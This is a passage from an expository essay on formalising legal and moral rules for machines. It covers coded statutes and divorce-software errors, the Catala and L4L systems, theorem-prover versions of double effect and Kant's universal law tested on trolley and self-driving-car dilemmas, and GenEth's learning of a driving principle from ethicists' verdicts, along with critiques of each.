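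Defenders of coded law reply that such choices are even harder to see in prose. An official who works from the statute book can date a foundling's citizenship either way without telling anyone or even noticing the choice, whereas a programmer has to write down one date or the other. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, argue that a trustworthy legal system should "make interpretive choices explicit and auditable" but need not remove discretion. Home Office officials who had helped to draft the Act saw the program in January 1984 and remarked that such a tool could also assist with drafting.

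The reply works well for choices that programmers make in the rules. Sergot and colleagues, for example, explained their decision about foundlings in print and noted that it would be very easy to change. The reply doesn't work for the official's "yes" unless the program requires and stores a reason. Making a choice visible also does little good if nobody looks at the code.

### Two faults in divorce software

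An error in the online version of Form E, which people in England and Wales use to disclose their finances during a divorce, went unnoticed for years. The form's calculator failed to subtract certain liabilities when working out net assets, so people with those debts appeared richer than they were. Nicola Matheson-Durrant of a family law clinic in Ascot noticed that a client's figures looked wrong and told the Ministry of Justice, according to The Independent's *Divorce error on form caused by UK Government software glitch could affect 20,000 people*.

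The ministry received the warning on 10 December 2015 and put a corrected form online four days later. The faulty formula had been online from April 2011 to January 2012 and again from April 2014. *Family Justice*, a minister's statement to Parliament (Vara, 2016), gives the final count, which was well below the early estimate in the headline. Court staff checked 36,527 cases and found the wrong total in 3,638. Of these, 1,403 were still under way, so staff could warn the court, and the other 2,235 had closed. The error may not have changed many of the settlements in the closed cases, because the parties often dispute or update the figures on the form, but the ministry wrote to everyone involved and let them apply free of charge to reopen their cases.

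The calculator did ordinary arithmetic and was not a symbolic system, and the instruction "subtract the debts" is not vague. It produced a total but had no equivalent of "how" to explain it. A list of the items in the total would have made the missing debts much easier to spot.

A later fault involved an actual statutory rule, which bars people in England and Wales from applying for a divorce before the end of the first year of marriage. The first online divorce service enforced this by making people wait a year and a day. Its replacement, launched in April 2022, let them apply after exactly a year, which was a day too early. Freer (2024), another justice minister, told Parliament that officials had reviewed all 90,431 applications from the seven and a half months before the correction and found 67 cases in which people who applied too early had received a final divorce order. The courts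 had two later opportunities to reject each of those applications and missed both, so human review gave little protection against a mistake in the software.

### Catala and L4L

Catala, a programming language for statutes, is meant to prevent mistakes like these. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented it in 2021. A lawyer and a programmer go through the statute together and put each piece of code directly under the passage it translates, so that a reviewer can check one against the other. The language also copies the way statutes deal with exceptions. For example, American tax law lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income, or $500,000 for many married couples who file jointly. In Catala, $250,000 is the default, and $500,000 replaces it for couples who qualify. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program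 reports a conflict instead of picking one.

Catala's designers proved that the core steps in translating this code into an ordinary program preserve its meaning, but the proof cannot show that the lawyer read the statute correctly. They also used the language to encode the rules for French family benefits and found a bug in the government's software.

Writing Catala still takes skilled people a lot of time. L4L, a system that Chen and colleagues built for Chinese criminal cases, uses language models for most of the translation. First, a model turns articles of the criminal code into logical conditions. The system tests these on real cases and repairs them where the results are far from the known outcomes. For each new case, one model takes the role of prosecutor and another that of defence lawyer. Each extracts facts from the case description and proposes articles that might apply. A solver,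 a program that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once, discards the articles that do not fit the facts. Another model then writes the verdict and proposes a sentence.

This works well for drug quantities. Chinese law punishes trafficking more heavily if the quantity is "relatively large". The Supreme People's Court has defined that phrase for MDMA as more than 20 grams and less than 100, so although it sounds as vague as "good character", the solver only has to compare numbers. The solver still needs the correct weight, and in the paper's example a man hands over 10 grams, yet both models record 6. This may be a slip in the write-up, and it doesn't change the sentencing band. But if the true weight had been 25 grams and the models had still recorded 6, the solver would have derived the wrong band even though its logic was correct.

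Chen and colleagues ran the whole system on the language model GPT-5.2 and compared it with the same model on its own. The first three rows of the table come from a large collection of Chinese criminal cases, and the last row comes from cases in which the researchers had changed a legally important fact. The scores for choosing provisions run from 0 to 100, and both wrong and missed provisions lower them.

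| Measure | GPT-5.2 alone | L4L |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing provisions on specific offences | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| Choosing general provisions, such as those on intent or mitigation | 31.1 | 39.1 |
| Average error in the sentence | 8.8 months | 8.3 months |
| Correctly updating the provisions after a changed fact | 59.6% | 62.6% |

These gains are real but modest. When Chen and colleagues removed the solver, the score on specific offences dropped to 61.0 and the average sentencing error rose to 20.9 months. They take this as evidence that the formal reasoning is essential. The system without the solver also did much worse than GPT-5.2 alone, so part of the solver's role seems to be correcting errors introduced by the other components. With the solver, the system proposed fewer wrong provisions on specific offences but missed more of the right ones. Chen and colleagues think this is the right tradeoff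 in criminal cases, where applying the wrong statute does more harm than overlooking one.

Open texture probably contributes to the low scores on general provisions. Case descriptions often only imply intent, a person's part in a crime and mitigating circumstances, and no court has defined these by a measurable quantity, such as a weight in grams. Chen and colleagues leave open-textured rules and case law to future work. In *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, Linna and Linna (2025) reviewed the main ways of strengthening language models for judicial work, including combining them with symbolic reasoning. They concluded that these methods solve narrow problems but still fall short where a judge must exercise discretion, such as in deciding what is "reasonable". They recommend that courts start with simple cases.

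## Double effect and universal law as tests for a theorem prover

Moral principles, unlike statutes, seldom have an official wording, and philosophers who accept the same principle often word it differently. Researchers have still tried to state two of them precisely enough for a theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof of a statement from given assumptions. One is the doctrine of double effect, which the smart home's program applied and which governs acts that do both good and harm. The other is Immanuel Kant's Formula of the Universal Law, which requires people to act only on principles they could also will everyone to follow.

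The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, under this doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a side effect of doing good, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The usual illustration is a runaway trolley heading for five people. In one version, you can switch it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Most people think you may throw the switch but not push the man, although each act kills one person and saves five. The doctrine explains this difference by the fact that the death on the side track contributes nothing to the rescue, whereas the man's body stops the trolley.

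### Four conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a logic they call the deontic cognitive event calculus. It records which events start and end which conditions in the world, and it has operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action complies with the doctrine if it meets four conditions:

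- **F1:** The action is not forbidden.
- **F2:** Its net benefit, added up to some time limit, is greater than a chosen threshold.
- **F3:** The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- **F4:** No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

They also wanted a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act. They left it for later because it requires difficult reasoning about situations that did not happen.

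The special operators keep a program from treating two descriptions of the same person as interchangeable in statements about what someone knows. Suppose a detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer, but does not know that Moe owns it. If "knows" were an ordinary predicate, a program could replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" and wrongly conclude that the detective knows Moe is the killer. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's theorem prover, ShadowProver, temporarily replaces each statement about knowledge or intention with an opaque label. It runs an ordinary prover on the result, applies separate rules for the operators, and repeats.

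F1 and part of F3 use negation as failure, as the nationality program does. An action counts as not forbidden if the prover finds no prohibition, and a harm counts as unintended if it finds no intention. The printed formula for F1 seems to have an extra negation. Read literally, it would reject any action the program could prove permissible, but the English sentence beside it makes the intended meaning clear.

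To define "means" for F4, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord have the program remove every statement that mentions anything involved in the harm, then check whether the good still follows. If the good no longer follows, and the harm came before it, the harm was a means to it. For example, if someone breaks a window by throwing a stone at it, the program can't derive the breakage without the statements about the stone, so the throw was a means to the breakage.

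Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that the test stops making intuitive sense when the two effects share an object. If someone hits a window with a bat, the program deletes both the bat and the window, which leaves no window to break. The test could therefore misclassify effects in ordinary cases. Suppose a drug makes a patient's hair fall out and later cures the patient. The hair loss is plainly a side effect, but it involves the patient, so the program deletes the patient, finds nobody cured, and classifies the hair loss as a means. They call the definition "far from perfect" but good enough for the trolley cases.

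### Switching and pushing

Their simulations use a smaller trolley problem, with two people on the main track at positions 4 and 5. The trolley starts at position 0 and moves forward one position per time step. In the first scenario, the agent can divert it at position 3 onto a side track where a third person stands. In the second, the agent can push the third person onto the main track at position 3, which stops the trolley. Each death has a value of −1, everything else is 0, and the threshold is 0.5.

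| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result for F4 | holds | fails |

The prover took another 0.57 seconds to establish F1 and F3 for both scenarios together. The scenarios differ only on F4. If the program deletes the third person from the first scenario, the switch still diverts the trolley and the two people survive. If it deletes the third person from the second, nothing stops the trolley and the two people die.

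F2 is supposed to hold in both scenarios, but the printed formula does not give that result. It adds the values of the conditions that the action starts and subtracts the values of those it ends. Throwing the switch starts one condition with a nonzero value, the third person's death. It ends none, because the other two have not died yet and being alive is worth 0. So the total is negative however far ahead the program looks, and F2 would forbid throwing the switch. The program has to compare the action with doing nothing. If each death counts once, throwing the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −2, so the benefit is 1, above the threshold. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord presumably made this comparison, since they simulated each scenario with and without the action and used the simulations for F2. But the formula omits it, so anyone who implemented the formula as printed would get the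 wrong verdict.

F3 does not distinguish the scenarios either. The researchers entered an obligation to keep the two people alive, and a rule of the logic turns an obligation the agent believes it has into an intention. Nothing in the model produces an intention to kill the third person, even when the agent pushes them in front of a trolley. The philosopher Frances Kamm has proposed a more permissive "doctrine of triple effect", which allows harm as a means if the agent does not intend it. A program that applied Kamm's doctrine with these intentions would permit the push.

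### A car that must swerve

Suppose two people step in front of a car that cannot stop in time. If it brakes in its lane, it will hit both of them. If it swerves, it will hit one cyclist. To keep the case simple, assume that anyone the car hits will die.

F1 depends on the traffic rules in the program. If swerving means crossing a solid line, and the rule against this has no exception for emergencies, the car must stay in its lane however many people are in it. The swerve passes F2 because it saves one life on balance compared with braking. If the programmer had compared it with driving on at full speed instead, even a swerve that was worse than braking might have passed. F3 holds if the planner's goal is to avoid the two people. F4 holds too, because the car would still miss them if the cyclist weren't there. The program therefore permits the swerve.

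Suppose the car can save the two people only by hitting a motorcyclist, because the collision will stop it before it reaches them. This resembles the push, and F4 should forbid it. But the result depends on how the programmer has described the scene. If the rider and the motorcycle are one object, deleting it leaves nothing to stop the car, so the death counts as a means. If they are two objects, the program deletes only the rider, the motorcycle still stops the car, and the death counts as a side effect. The programmer may have chosen between these descriptions for reasons unrelated to ethics.

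### Tracing causes

In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) had already automated double effect in another way. They objected to earlier programs in which the programmer labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional, because the computer then only repeated the programmer's moral judgment. Their own program applies a separate layer of ethical rules to a model of the world that contains no ethics.

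The program traces chains of causes through the model, in which an event causes a condition that makes another event possible. It also determines what each event prevents by checking whether the event removed something that a later event needed. Throwing the switch directly prevents the crash with the five workers. If the agent pushes the man instead, the program finds that the crash with him prevents the crash with the five. One of its rules forbids any action that causes one undesirable event which then prevents another, so it rejects the push.

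Tracing causes also gives the right answer in a case where simply asking what would have happened otherwise does not. Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw another if she does not. Suzy caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her. Berreby and colleagues' program gets this right because it follows the chain of events that actually occurred.

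They do not represent intentions. They treat using a harm as a means as equivalent to intending it, which combines the two conditions into one. An inspector therefore needs a causal model of what the machine will do but no access to its goals. The disadvantage is that the program cannot flag a harm that is itself the machine's goal, unless the harm is also a means to something good.

The two systems also weigh harm differently. Berreby and colleagues count the people involved and reject an action only if it harms more people than it helps, so a car could swerve away from one pedestrian and into another. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's system would forbid that swerve because its net benefit would be 0, below the threshold of 0.5. Both rules are reasonable readings of the requirement that the good be proportionate to the harm, and neither logic provides a way to choose between them.

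### The same dilemmas under three theories

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, compared double effect with an outcome-based theory and a duty-based one. They applied all three to the man on the bridge and to their own dilemma about a military drone. The drone's mission is to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone can destroy it, the launcher fires at a supply shed near civilians. The drone can either block the missile, which will destroy the drone and leave the factory exposed, or continue its mission and let the missile harm the civilians.

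| Decision | Outcome-based | Duty-based | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | acceptable | unacceptable | unacceptable |
| Do nothing | unacceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Drone blocks the missile | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Drone continues its mission | unacceptable | acceptable | depends on the method of comparison |

Double effect rules out both options in the bridge case. Pushing the man uses his death as a means, and doing nothing allows five deaths for the sake of one life. A car's planner still has to choose a trajectory, so it needs another rule for cases in which every option fails. The systems also differ on why the push is wrong. Bonnemains and colleagues label it as bad in itself, while Berreby and colleagues treat the act as neutral and object only to its place in the causal chain.

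The drone verdicts depend even more on the designers' choices. The outcome-based model could not produce a verdict until Bonnemains and colleagues ranked human lives above goods. For double effect, they tried two tests for comparing a set of harms with a set of benefits. The first requires each harm to be proportionate to at least one benefit, and the second requires each benefit to have at least one harm that is proportionate to it. They assumed that protecting the factory could justify harm to the civilians but that keeping the drone intact could not. Continuing the mission therefore passes the first test but fails the second, because the harm to the civilians is not proportionate to the benefit of an intact drone. If protecting the factory had been the only benefit, the decision would have passed both tests. It is hard to defend any reading of a moral theory in which an additional benefit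 makes a decision unacceptable.

Double effect also forbids the drone to block the missile, because the drone's destruction is the means of saving the civilians. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a revised version of the doctrine, in which an agent may use a harm as a means if it knows that the bad effects will fall only on itself. This might not help the drone, since its loss also puts the factory at risk.

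Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) built HERA, a software library for making such comparisons routinely. It applies several ethical principles to the same model of a situation, and a robot called IMMANUEL uses it to explain ethical decisions to people.

### Could everyone act on this reason?

Kant's test starts from the agent's reasons for acting. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, express it as a generalisation principle: it must be rational for you to believe that everyone with your reasons could do the same thing while those reasons still applied to you. Suppose you steal a watch from an open display because you want one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install better security and you could no longer get away with it, so your plan fails the test.

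The principle produces a "test proposition", a factual claim that must be true for the action to be ethical. A survey of shop owners or a machine-learning system might provide evidence of whether shops would react in that way. Learning is used only to supply facts about how people behave, never the moral principle itself.

Their example from driving is an ambulance whose software turns on the siren whenever this will make the journey faster. If every ambulance did this on every trip, other drivers might start to ignore sirens, and the siren would no longer save time, so the rule fails the universal law test. If the designer adds the condition that a patient's life is in danger, the rule will probably pass, because drivers already make way for ambulances in emergencies. The ambulance may behave identically on a particular trip under either rule, but the verdicts differ because the stated reasons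 differ.

That creates a loophole, because anyone could add conditions until a bad plan passed. Kim and colleagues require the reasons to be the most general set that the agent takes to justify the action. A thief who would steal any item cannot give a reason that applies only to watches. For a vehicle, they treat the software's designer as the agent, so an inspector has to ask what the designer regarded as sufficient reason for the siren. An explicit rule gives the inspector a written answer, but it may not be the designer's real reason.

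They add a principle of autonomy, which forbids actions that you must believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plans. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking is compatible with the plans of the driver behind, who may still avoid a crash. Failing to brake is not compatible with the pedestrian's plans, so the car must brake. This answer is sensible, but it depends on the difference between improbable and impossible. By the same reasoning, the car would have to brake even if a serious crash behind it were 99% likely. And if the pedestrian had a small chance of jumping clear, failing to brake would seem to be permitted too. Double effect would at least require comparing the expected harms, if someone supplied the probabilities.

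### False promises and collections of cells

Olson's *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (April 2026) goes further into Kant's own theory with the Formula of the Universal Law Logic. The logic evaluates maxims, which have the form "I will do this action for this purpose". For example, Karli intends to make her friend Jan a false promise of repayment in order to get money to travel.

The first step is to replace the names with variables. The result is a universal law: everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. The program then supposes that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim, and looks for a contradiction. To find one it needs three facts about the world:

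- Somebody else also wants money to travel.
- A promise to repay gets someone money only if the other person believes it.
- People believe such promises only if nobody breaks them.

In the imagined world, the other person who wants to travel makes a false promise too. People stop believing promises, so a false promise no longer gets anyone money. But Karli's maxim depends on hers getting her the money. She has willed both that her promise gets her the money and that it does not, so the maxim is impermissible.

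The logic contains no explicit rule against lying. Similar proofs rule out murdering a rival for a job and gaining leisure by never helping anyone. The last proof assumes that nobody can survive without some help from others. The logic can also distinguish two acts of cutting someone with a knife. Killing a rival for a job is impermissible, but a surgeon may cut a willing patient to save the patient's life, because that purpose would still succeed if every surgeon did the same. A simple rule against causing harm would forbid the surgery unless it included an exception.

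The program's verdicts depend heavily on the facts that replace the moral rules. Without the three facts about promises, it would find no contradiction and would permit the lie. The third fact is also false as written, because it implies that a single broken promise would destroy everyone's trust. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that the logic needs a way to express "few" and "most".

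A deeper problem is that the verdict can depend on how the act is described. Karli's murder of Jan could truthfully be described as destroying a collection of cells, and the logic may then permit it. Olson, like the philosophers Barbara Herman and Onora O'Neill, thinks that choosing the right description probably requires moral judgment. In that case, the hardest part of the evaluation happens before the proof begins, as it did with the motorcyclist.

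### Who supplies the inputs

In all these systems, people make many of the moral judgments before the prover starts. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote in the obligation to save the two people and set the value of a death. They would have liked the agent to derive the obligation from something more basic, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects to save the people on the track. They chose double effect partly because experiments had found that people's judgments fit it regardless of background. Those experiments show how people judge one another, but in an experiment by Malle and colleagues, people judged the same choice differently depending on whether a human or a robot had made it.

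Bonnemains and colleagues describe at length the subjective choices they had to make about which facts to include, which effects were good, how to rank them, and which decisions were bad in themselves. Like the defenders of coded law, they argue that a formal model at least shows where such choices are made. For example, anyone who dislikes the drone verdict can trace it to the method of comparison.

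None of the three double-effect programs handles uncertainty, although a car's planner works with chances of a collision rather than certain deaths. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged this gap, and their *Strength Factors* (2017) partly addresses it. It grades beliefs on five levels, from acceptable to certain, and gives a conclusion the strength of its weakest premise. The scale is meant to be easier for ordinary users to understand than probabilities. However, the system treats whatever an agent perceives as certain, so it does not help with mistakes in grounding. The paper describes work in progress, and in 2019 Govindarajulu and colleagues still left uncertainty out of their core requirements for a logic of ethics.

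### Reading a machine's intentions

In an example by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, two self-driving cars each have to hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. The first is trying to spare the human, while the second has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the first complies with double effect, but nobody could tell which car that was from the collision alone.

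An inspector also cannot infer a machine's intentions from what it values. Most people would value a million dollars very highly but do not intend to win it, because they know they probably can't. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord therefore require a "gray box", a system in which an inspector can see at least the intentions and prohibitions. A classical planner easily meets the requirement for intentions because a programmer gives it an explicit goal. For a system that only maximises a reward, they suggest dividing its states into separate good and bad effects and adding explicit goals. They say that a complete black box, which turns sensor data into actions, would be impossible to verify. It could output a description of its intentions, but the inspector would have to trust that the description was true.

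A learned driving system is close to a black box in this sense. Kim and colleagues respond that explicit rules should govern the ethically relevant decisions, and they quote a 2018 report that many companies were moving towards rule-based AI for self-driving cars. Other developers, such as Wayve, have instead pursued end-to-end learning. Kim and colleagues also suggest extracting approximate rules from a learned system and evaluating those. But an approximation may be least accurate in rare emergencies, the cases double effect is meant to handle.

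Another option, used in GRACE, is to keep the moral reasons in a separate module. The module in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* is based on the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons. An inspector can read the module's reasons, but they are not the learned agent's own. If the dog-killing car had such a module, the module would rightly allow it to hit the dog to spare the human, and the car's preference for killing dogs would remain hidden until the car had another chance to act on it.

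## GenEth, a driving principle learned from agreed cases

People who disagree about moral principles often agree about what someone should do in a particular case. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built a program called GenEth that uses this agreement. An ethicist gives the program verdicts on individual dilemmas, and it searches for a readable principle that fits all the verdicts (Anderson and Anderson, 2014).

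The Andersons took their view of morality from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not causing harm, and that any of them can be overridden by another. When duties conflict, Ross relied on the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people. GenEth turns such convictions into a rule for one narrow kind of decision.

### Scoring a dilemma

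In the Andersons' driving example, a driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something, and the car can either take control or leave the driver alone. The ethicist lists five ethically relevant features of these actions: preventing a collision, staying in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. Each feature has a duty to maximise or minimise it, and here the car should maximise all five. Every action then gets a whole number for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

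Suppose a driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane on an empty road. Taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for driver autonomy. Leaving the driver alone scores −1 for staying in lane and 1 for autonomy. The ethicist judges that the car should take control, so the program subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one. The result, 2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy, is a positive case. Reversing the signs gives a negative case, which represents the wrong verdict.

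The first three cases look like this after subtraction:

| Situation | Verdict | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver drifts in and out of the lane | take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | leave alone | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

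### From three verdicts to a rule

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from positive and negative examples. The finished principle must cover every positive case and no negative ones. It consists of one or more clauses, and each clause sets a minimum difference between two actions for every duty. One action is preferable to another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause.

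The program starts with a single clause whose minimums are so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. It raises the minimums step by step until the clause covers no negative cases. If the clause then no longer covers some positive cases, the program adds another clause with the lowest possible minimums and raises those in the same way. It stops when the clauses together cover every positive case.

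With only case 1 entered, the lowest possible difference on any duty is −2. The negative case has −2 for autonomy, so the program raises that minimum to −1 and is finished. Case 2 breaks this rule, because the right action there scores −2 for autonomy. The program starts again and reaches a clause that requires at least −1 for both lane and autonomy. That clause excludes both negative cases but misses the drifting driver, so the program adds a clause that requires at least 1 for lane. Case 3 introduces two new features but changes nothing, since the rule already covers it and excludes its reverse. In words, the rule is:

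```
Action A is preferable to action B
IF    A is no more than 1 point behind B on staying in lane
AND   A is no more than 1 point behind B on the driver's autonomy
OR
IF    A is at least 1 point ahead of B on staying in lane
```

This rule fits all three verdicts but would be dangerous on the road. Suppose a driver is about to hit someone and has not braked. Taking control and leaving the driver alone tie on staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone does better on autonomy, so under this rule the car does nothing. This is the Andersons' sixth case, and their verdict is that the car should take control.

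No rule can fit if the same scores describe both a positive and a negative case. This would happen if the ethicist had scored the trip to hospital only for autonomy and speed. It would then have the same scores as a trip at the same speed for no good reason, but the ethicist wants opposite verdicts on the two trips. GenEth detects such contradictions, and the ethicist then has to change a verdict, add a feature such as harm, or use a wider range of scores.

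### The driving principle

The other two cases concern a driver who greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason, and one who starts to brake for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind. In both, the car should take control. From all six cases, GenEth derived a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if it meets any of these conditions:

- It is at least 1 point ahead on staying in lane.
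- It is at least 1 point ahead on preventing a collision.
- It is at least 1 point ahead on preventing harm.
- It is at least 1 point ahead on the speed limit and no more than 1 behind on preventing harm.
- It is no more than 1 point behind on lane, autonomy, speed limit and preventing harm.

The fourth clause lets the car stop a driver from speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. An inspector can trace each clause to the cases it covers, so the car's explanation can include a precedent as well as a rule. The Andersons had proved in earlier work that a fixed-weight sum of the duties could not capture the relationships between them.

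The principle still has a serious gap. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back towards them. Taking control satisfies the first clause because it does better at staying in lane, while leaving the driver alone satisfies the third because it does better at preventing harm. Under the principle, each action is therefore preferable to the other, and the two rank as equally good. Adding this situation as a seventh case would force the program to qualify the clause about lanes. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system might do, and GenEth's help system suggests what type of case to add next.

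### Five ethicists and 28 questions

To evaluate GenEth's principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists what they call an Ethical Turing Test. It had 28 multiple-choice questions on assisted driving, search and rescue, medication reminders, and whether to challenge a patient's treatment decision. The ethicists chose the same answer as the system 123 times out of 140, or 88%. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

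One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed on 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%, which is still well above the roughly 50% expected from guessing between two actions.

About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from, including six of the eight on driving. The program was bound to reproduce the verdicts on those cases, so these questions tested only whether other ethicists agreed with them. The project depends on such agreement, but only about 11 questions tested whether the principles extend to new cases. Two of these were about driving, one on mild speeding and the other on a simpler version of the hay bale case.

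The test also left out grounding, since the ethicists read descriptions in English while the program worked from scores that people had already assigned. In the hospital case, the evidence for an emergency is the destination set in the car's navigation system, but a nurse who was late for work would set the same destination.

Even perfect agreement would not prove a principle right. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, object that an intuition is not an argument and that morally irrelevant details can sway it. They add that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's, but admit in a footnote that their evidence is indirect, because the review they cite compared ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour.

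Another of Hooker and Kim's objections doesn't seem to apply to GenEth. In their example, a company can benefit ten thousand shareholders by getting an innocent manager sent to prison. They argue that the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefit, but at only −2 if there were one shareholder. That would be a problem for a program that added up scores, but GenEth sets minimums. If an ethicist rejects the company's plan, the program has to learn a minimum for autonomy, and no amount of benefit can make up for falling below it.

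The Andersons say that machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is also a choice, as do Tolmeijer and colleagues in their own work. In the driving example, a machine that declines to choose leaves the driver alone, which is one of the two options.

### Asking the public instead

In *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), the Andersons and other researchers later proposed that the public could decide when experts disagree. Experts choose the features, and researchers write short scenarios in which those features conflict. Members of the public say what should happen in each scenario. Inductive logic programming then turns the majority verdicts into a rule for machines, which people can also read as a policy.

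Awad and colleagues tried this on 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. About 1,200 people gave some 15,500 answers. The people at risk differed in number, age, sex and whether they were crossing legally. In all 16 dilemmas, the majority chose to spare those who were crossing legally.

A single condition on legality would therefore have fitted every verdict, but the program found a longer rule with extra conditions on age and sex. Suppose one person is crossing legally and the car cannot tell that person's sex. Under the printed rule, the car should spare this person rather than two men crossing illegally, but it has no preference if the two are women. Nothing in the votes supports this difference, which presumably comes from how the program searched.

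Awad and colleagues also describe an algorithm that works in the opposite direction, starting with the narrowest possible rule and widening it, in the hope of a clearer policy. The resulting rule covers the negative version of the first dilemma, so it approves both options there, although they state that it covers no negative cases. The published calculation also uses verdicts from a policy that the researchers had invented as an illustration. When applied to the public's verdicts, the algorithm gives a rule that requires a 3-point lead on legality, which matches what the majority chose.

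Even an accurate summary of the votes would show only which answer is popular. Awad and colleagues recognise that voters may be biased or poorly informed and that a majority can systematically disadvantage a minority. They recommend using a nationally representative sample in practice, but their own respondents were mostly college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. Counting only the majority verdict also gives a 51% vote the same effect as a 99% vote.

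A justified answer rests on reasons that would still hold if most people rejected it. If voters decided that cars should always protect their passengers, the vote would explain why a government adopted the rule, but it would not show that the rule was fair to pedestrians. A contribution to *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) argues that designers should therefore look for independently justifiable principles rather than learn values from data. Polling ethicists raises the same problem, although they can be asked for their reasons. Where several answers are defensible and a car needs one, a fair vote is a reasonable way to choose, as long as nobody treats the result as proof that the chosen answer is morally right.

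Courts have a similar reason to keep learned rules separate from authoritative ones. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) wrote articles of the Italian Criminal Code as rules by hand and used inductive logic programming to learn further rules from past judgments. They marked each learned rule so that a judge can see whether a proposed outcome rests on the code alone or also on earlier decisions. Italian courts may treat those decisions as suggestions but not as part of the code.

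### When a feature changes sides

In GenEth, a feature always counts in the same direction. If an action is preferable, making it better at staying in lane can never make it less preferable. Programs that compare court cases by factors, which are recurring facts that each favour one side, rely on a similar assumption.

Moral particularists reject it. The best-known of them, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, argues that a feature can count for an act in one case, against it in another and not at all in a third. Wiping sweat from someone's brow is usually considerate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that you have no reason to do it for a torturer. Likewise, the fact that an act is illegal is normally a reason against it, but may be a reason for it when someone is protesting an unjust law.

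The standard reply is to make the principle more complicated. A promise is a reason to act unless the promised act is immoral, someone forced you to make the promise, or another exception applies, and the list of exceptions has no obvious end. An ethicist using GenEth would do this by adding features. Suppose a driver moves partly out of the lane to let an ambulance through. The original five features could describe this driver exactly as they describe the one who was drifting, but here the car should not take control. If the ethicist adds a feature for making way for emergency vehicles, the program can find a rule that fits both verdicts.

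This method works for any finite list of cases, because the ethicist can keep adding features until no two conflicting cases have the same ones, so its success is weak evidence against particularism. The method also misdescribes the reason. In the revised rule, staying in lane still counts in favour of taking control, but making way for the ambulance outweighs it. A particularist could say that staying in lane has no value while it blocks an ambulance. The car would act the same way on either view, but its explanation would be different.

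Particularists distinguish a reason from an enabler, a condition that allows something else to be a reason. For example, the fact that nobody forced you to make a promise isn't a reason to keep it, but it allows the promise to be a reason. GenEth has no direct way to represent enablers, because it keeps only the differences between two actions. The ambulance is behind the car whichever action the car takes, so subtraction would remove that fact. The ethicist has to account for it in the scores, so some of the sensitivity to context is in the scoring instead of the readable principle.

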